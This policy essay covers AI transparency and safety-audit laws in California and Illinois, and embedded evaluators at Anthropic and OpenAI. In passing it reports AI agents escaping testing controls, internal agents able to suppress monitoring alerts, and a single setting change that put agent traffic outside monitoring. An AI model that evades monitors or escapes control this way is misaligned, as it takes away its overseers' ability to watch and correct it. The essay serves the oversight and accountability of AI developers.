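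xAI's best argument may be about timing. AB 2013 covers systems that developers built and released before legislators passed it. Those developers had no notice that they would have to describe their data, as Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* points out, so they could not have planned around the rule as Monsanto could after 1978. On the other hand, the law asks only for a high-level summary. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published theirs, the Institute for Law & AI notes. This makes it harder to believe that every summary must destroy a secret, although xAI's data could differ from theirs.

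The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed skeptical of the company and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. They had not published a decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Judges' questions at a hearing do not reliably predict how they will rule.

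The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization, supports the law. In a court brief described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that a few large companies control what people can learn about the AI systems they use, and that disclosure laws help people make informed choices as consumers and citizens. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects the lawsuit to preview arguments against other AI laws. A win for California would help defend SB 53, which already lets companies redact their secrets. It would do less for Hattingh's exception, because an order to publish the idea behind Alder's test would reveal the core of a secret, while a data summary may reveal very little.

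### Objections to an exception

Lawyers for AI companies could fairly call the proposed standard vague. Alder may believe that disclosing a success rate of 46 out of 50 leaves the public "reasonably" informed, while the attorney general wants the whole method. Hattingh would address this by combining the general rule with fixed categories, notifying companies of any challenge and letting them respond. The attorney general could also publish short decisions, with the secrets removed, to show companies how it ruled in earlier cases. Until those decisions exist, the state should not fine a company for a redaction made in good faith.

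The effect on investment is more worrying, because the exception would most affect the most informative new tests. If Alder expects to lose any method that proves important to safety, it may keep using an old, well-known one. Substitute disclosure reduces this risk because Alder can keep its 14 words secret by paying for an outside trial, which would probably cost much less than the secret is worth.

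A company could also avoid the exception by writing less. Hattingh points out that developers could still choose much of what goes into their documents and how to phrase it, and gives this as a reason the burden would be light. This freedom is also a serious weakness, because the attorney general cannot review a method that Alder never mentions. An exception would work much better with a rule requiring developers to report how they checked the accuracy of every test on which a release depends.

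Officials may also misjudge what a secret is worth. An attorney general's staff could take Alder's 14 words for a minor detail and publish something that took two years of work. Officials can later release a passage they wrongly withheld, but they can't undo a publication. The state should therefore wait, perhaps for 21 days after its decision, before publishing, so that Alder can ask a judge to step in. If the state publishes and a court later finds that it took Alder's property, the state can pay compensation. The prospect of having to pay a large sum would give officials a good reason to look for a partial disclosure first.

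It could also give them a reason to do nothing, and Oregon's record suggests that this failure is more likely. Legislators could require the attorney general to decide each disputed claim by a deadline and to publish yearly totals. They could also let members of the public ask for a review, as federal law on hazardous chemicals does. The work should be manageable. If ten developers each published four reports a year, with four secrecy claims per report, about the rate in Oregon's early reports, the state would receive 160 claims a year. At two working days per claim, fewer than two full-time reviewers could examine them all.

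## Checking that a plan was followed

To check that Alder ran the tests it promised, someone has to compare its March plan with its June report. An attorney general who reviews every redaction may establish that Alder was entitled to make them, but not that it ran the tests. A patient outsider can do much of the comparison in a day, using the approach Goldacre's team took with clinical trials.

### Comparing the two documents

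1. **Collect the dated texts.** The reader needs the plan, its record of changes, the report, and the version of the framework that applied when testing began. It is worth saving copies, because companies edit their web pages. If Alder deposited a cryptographic hash, the reader recalculates it from the released file.
2. **List the tests promised and the tests reported.** Suppose the plan names six tests and the report gives six results. The totals agree, but Alder may have dropped one test and added another, which is obvious only when the names stand side by side. The list should also give each test's number of tasks, scoring rule and pass mark.
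3. **Compare model versions and dates.** If Alder tested a version from April 20 and released one from June 18, the report should say what training came in between and which tests Alder repeated.
4. **Read the redaction notes against the list.** Hiding how Alder wrote its practice tasks leaves the score readable. Hiding whether the score counts the average attempt or the best of ten does not.
5. **Look for changes without reasons.** For each change, the reader needs its date, the reason, and whether the person who approved it had seen any scores.
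6. **Ask Alder about the rest.** Some mismatches will be clerical errors, and a company that can explain one should get the chance before anybody publishes an accusation.

The reader then gives each line of the list one of five verdicts: it matches, Alder changed it and gave a reason, Alder changed it without giving a reason, it is missing, or the reader cannot tell. "Cannot tell" does not imply wrongdoing, and it will be the most common verdict when a company published no plan and the reader has to use its framework instead.

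### A real case: Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. No law required it to file an evaluation plan first, so the promises to check it against have to come from its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The model's system card reports test results, and a separate risk report from the same month assesses the risks. One section of the risk report covers the risk of catastrophe if Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automates research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that section externally and later updated its review.

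The table applies the procedure to the framework, the risk report and METR's reviews. It does not check the system card's individual scores.

| Check | What a reader finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Which framework applied | Anthropic rewrote its policy in the month it released the model | Cannot tell without the dates of the tests |
| Outside scrutiny | The policy promises evaluations by external parties "as appropriate", and METR reviewed part of the risk report | Matches |
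| Stability of the report | METR updated its review in anticipation of changes to the public report | Changed; the reader has to compare versions |
| Redactions | METR had seen five passages that the public version of a report it reviewed leaves out | Missing for the public, but an independent reader has seen them |
| Supporting evidence | METR also used a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions | Cannot tell |
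| Tests and pass marks fixed before the results | Anthropic had no duty to deposit a plan | Cannot tell from these documents |

The match in the second row is weak evidence that the plan was followed, because almost any amount of outside testing could count as "appropriate". Other frameworks contain similar qualifiers, which make it hard for a reader to catch a company breaking its promise. Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments quotes OpenAI's promise to work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible" and Google DeepMind's to include them "as appropriate".

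METR's access provides a stronger check. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers try to mark each place where non-public evidence informed their conclusions, so readers know which judgments they are taking on trust. But METR was reviewing an argument that Anthropic had written. If a company ran a test and never mentioned it, two dozen questions about the text might not reveal it. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but the public documents are not enough to rule it out.

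### What the Illinois auditor can check

From January 1, 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an auditor who can read the unredacted originals. A company that first qualifies as a large developer after that date has 90 days to hire one. According to Latham & Watkins, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may pay for the audit but may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor also needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates at first, because financial auditors may lack the technical knowledge and safety researchers may never have run an audit.

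The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act, describe every material deviation and the reason for it, and recommend improvements. The report also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. It names the people who did the audit, discloses their conflicts of interest and explains their method. The public gets a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report.

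This audit is the strongest check in any of the three state laws, but it covers only compliance with the act, and so with the company's framework. If Alder keeps its March plan outside the framework, the auditor may have no reason to examine it. Alder could bring the plan within the audit by adding one sentence to the framework that commits the company to depositing and following a dated plan. The independence rules also leave Alder free to look for a lenient auditor.

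The auditor will have to check a sample of the transcripts. Suppose Alder's 100 intrusion tasks and their reruns produced 200 transcripts, and somebody altered 10 of them. An auditor who checks 20 at random has about a 66% chance of drawing at least one altered transcript. Checking 60 raises the chance to about 97%. These figures are upper limits on the chance of detecting the alteration, because they assume that the auditor recognizes any altered transcript in the sample.

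### Internal audit

Companies can also check their own compliance. An internal audit team works for the company but reports directly to its board, which gives it some independence from the managers it examines. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, note that such teams are standard in listed companies and banks. They found little evidence that outside assurance of AI developers covered compliance with the developers' own safety frameworks; evaluators mostly tested particular models.

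The European code of practice has companies assign responsibility for providing assurance about their risk management and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. It doesn't specify whether employees or an outside firm should do the work.

Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it, and of governance, meaning who makes decisions and who can overrule them. Model audits give the most direct evidence about danger, but they are expensive, can delay a release and go out of date quickly. Governance audits are cheaper and stay current for longer. Most of the questions about Alder's plan are about governance, such as whether the pass mark in the June report matched the one on file and whether the head of safety made the decision that the plan reserved for that post. To answer them, an auditor needs access to dated records but little machine-learning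 expertise.

Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of one major model release roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would happen about once every three releases. Alder could have its internal auditors check each plan before release and use the yearly outside audit to test whether they did so properly. The internal checks could catch mistakes, but they would do little to convince skeptics because the public would normally see none of that work.

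### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded assessor works inside a developer's offices with access to its systems, documents and staff. Charnock and colleagues give an example of what such an assessor can find. In March 2026, a METR researcher tested Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents and found that the monitoring covered only traffic labeled as coming from one program, Claude Code. Changing a single setting relabeled the traffic, so it was no longer monitored. Anthropic could have sincerely stated in public that it monitored Claude Code's traffic and still have missed this gap.

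In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now had employee-like access. OpenAI made a similar announcement in November, covering four organizations. The table compares the terms of both arrangements and of an earlier OpenAI pilot.

| Assessor | What it examines | What the public gets | What the developer controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks inside the company, with employee-like access | METR's reports | Narrow redactions, but no veto |
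| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Two reports | Redaction of confidential material, but not of findings merely because they are unfavorable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Independent publication | Redaction of confidential material; requests for delay |
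| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A report under Transluce's editorial control | Redaction of non-public material; a ban on results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Lessons as the work progresses | Redaction of confidential material; requests for delay |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | The monitoring of internal agents | A broad summary of a 61-page report | Redactions that the evaluators could not disclose |

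OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the general right to redact and to ask for delay. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had already said in September that it wanted time to fix findings before publication. Such a delay is sensible for a security hole that outsiders could exploit, but much less so for a finding that the company skipped a test, which nobody can exploit.

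Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of disclosure, from silence to a detailed report. They also discuss letting evaluators publish any unresolved disagreement with the company, and an exit clause that lets the company block the findings as long as the public learns the purpose and dates of the visit. Such a clause might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but it would suppress the reports that readers most need.

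As a middle course, the evaluator can vouch that the redactions don't hide anything important. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. This is useful if readers trust METR. They cannot count the omissions themselves because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, METR removed some context without marking each omission. The pilot at OpenAI offered readers less assurance. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions and expected more transparency next time.

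Two of OpenAI's restrictions seem especially harmful. First, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce staff will work with at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI, but may publish nothing about such models, which outsiders have no other way to examine. The full findings will, however, go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Second, Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, so readers at least know where to be suspicious.

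### A promise checked against its terms

The comparison procedure can be applied to OpenAI's program. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". In November, Transluce wrote that its own access was not comparable. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the assessors' team members and chooses which of its staff they may speak to.

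OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Screening visitors for security risks is also ordinary practice. The promise is therefore best judged as not yet kept, with some reason to expect further progress. Transluce, for instance, plans a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027.

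The choice of subjects is a bigger problem for checking whether a plan was followed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomes the four projects but observes that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. An assessor could find a serious flaw in a model without checking whether the company had promised to test for it. To check whether Alder kept its commitments, an assessor would need the March plan, the log of every test run and the right to ask why a run is missing from the report.

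### Employees who report a broken promise

The employees who ran the test are the most likely to know that Alder moved its pass mark. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents from retaliation if they report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. Illinois has copied much of this.

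SB 53 protects only covered employees, and a programmer on the product team who sees the altered file may not count as one. California's general whistleblower law still protects workers who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal. SB 53's list of people to whom employees can report also leaves out outside evaluators, so a tester who tells someone from METR about the pass mark cannot rely on that clause.

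Recent events at OpenAI show that the second gap matters in practice. According to Mowshowitz, the company fired three safety researchers closely involved with METR's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more reluctant to talk to assessors. All three researchers regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls outside auditors bargaining over small improvements in access after Altman had promised them far more.

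Charnock and colleagues recommend that agreements with assessors explicitly preserve whistleblowing rights. Legislators could also add accredited assessors to the list of people to whom employees may safely report.

### False statements

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. Neither prohibition applies to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

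Suppose Alder reports that it reviewed 300,000 conversations when it had reviewed only 180,000. Alder probably has a defense if a new software fault counted some conversations twice and nobody had reason to suspect it. But if an engineer had warned managers about the fault in May, the statement looks unreasonable even if the person who wrote it believed it.

A dated plan makes this rule much easier to enforce, because the attorney general can use it to prove that Alder moved a pass mark, without having to find emails or a witness.

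The rule is less effective against broken promises. Altman's pledge concerned the future, and breaking a promise does not prove that it was false when made. SB 53's duty to comply applies to what a company writes in its framework, so a pledge in a speech or a social media post creates a much weaker obligation. It therefore matters whether the company adds a new promise to its framework.

### California's suit against OpenAI

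The earlier dispute over OpenAI's release safeguards turned on the wording of its framework. California's suit against the company takes a different route.

On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and another for public nuisance, meaning harm to a community or a considerable number of people. Neither is a separate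 claim under SB 53.

According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state says as part of its first claim that OpenAI assured the public that its experimental tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, while the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. For the nuisance claim, the state argues that the danger to businesses, institutions and internet users outweighed the value of unsafe testing, an argument that doesn't depend on what OpenAI told the public.

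The state is asking a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for one violation of SB 53. A court could count violations differently, but the order to change practices would probably matter more than the penalties.

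OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations, and the 80 incidents are OpenAI's own count of lost control, not of confirmed attacks.

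That reply raises a fair worry that companies may look less closely or write less down after seeing a competitor's disclosures used against it in a lawsuit. Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's disclosures, including its October report that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts. A court could reduce this danger by imposing a lighter penalty on a company that disclosed promptly, while still holding it answerable for what it disclosed.

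The case also shows that an attorney general may see little even with formal powers. Bonta opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI. According to the complaint, the company answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state's account is right, officials who suspect that a company broke its plan could spend months trying to obtain the plan, which is a good reason to deposit a copy before testing starts.

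### Whether developers will promise less

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Alder could replace "15 points" with "a meaningful increase", and it would then be almost impossible to show that it had broken its promise. This objection to relying on frameworks is the hardest to dismiss, because lawyers review a framework before publication and their job is to limit the company's legal risk.

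The evidence since SB 53 took effect in January 2026 is thin and mixed. In February, Anthropic replaced the policy that contained its pause commitment, and in May it revised its chemical and biological threshold without making clear whether it had raised or lowered it. But in the same period it opened part of its risk report to METR's criticism, and it later gave METR's staff desks in its offices. The company may be becoming more open in practice while its formal commitments weaken.

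None of this shows that the law caused the changes. Competition and faster progress in AI would also give companies reason to loosen their commitments, and OpenAI's hedge about outside evaluators dates from 2025, before the law applied. The 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored also predate 2026. The obvious test would be to score the current versions on the same 65 criteria, preferably with separate totals for promises that became more precise and those that disappeared.

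Legislators could still remedy this by extending the idea of a common template from monitoring plans to frameworks and evaluation plans. Alder could still choose a weak limit, but it would have to publish it where readers could compare it with its competitors' limits. California's nuisance claim, if it succeeds, would also help, because a company can't escape that kind of liability by making no promises.
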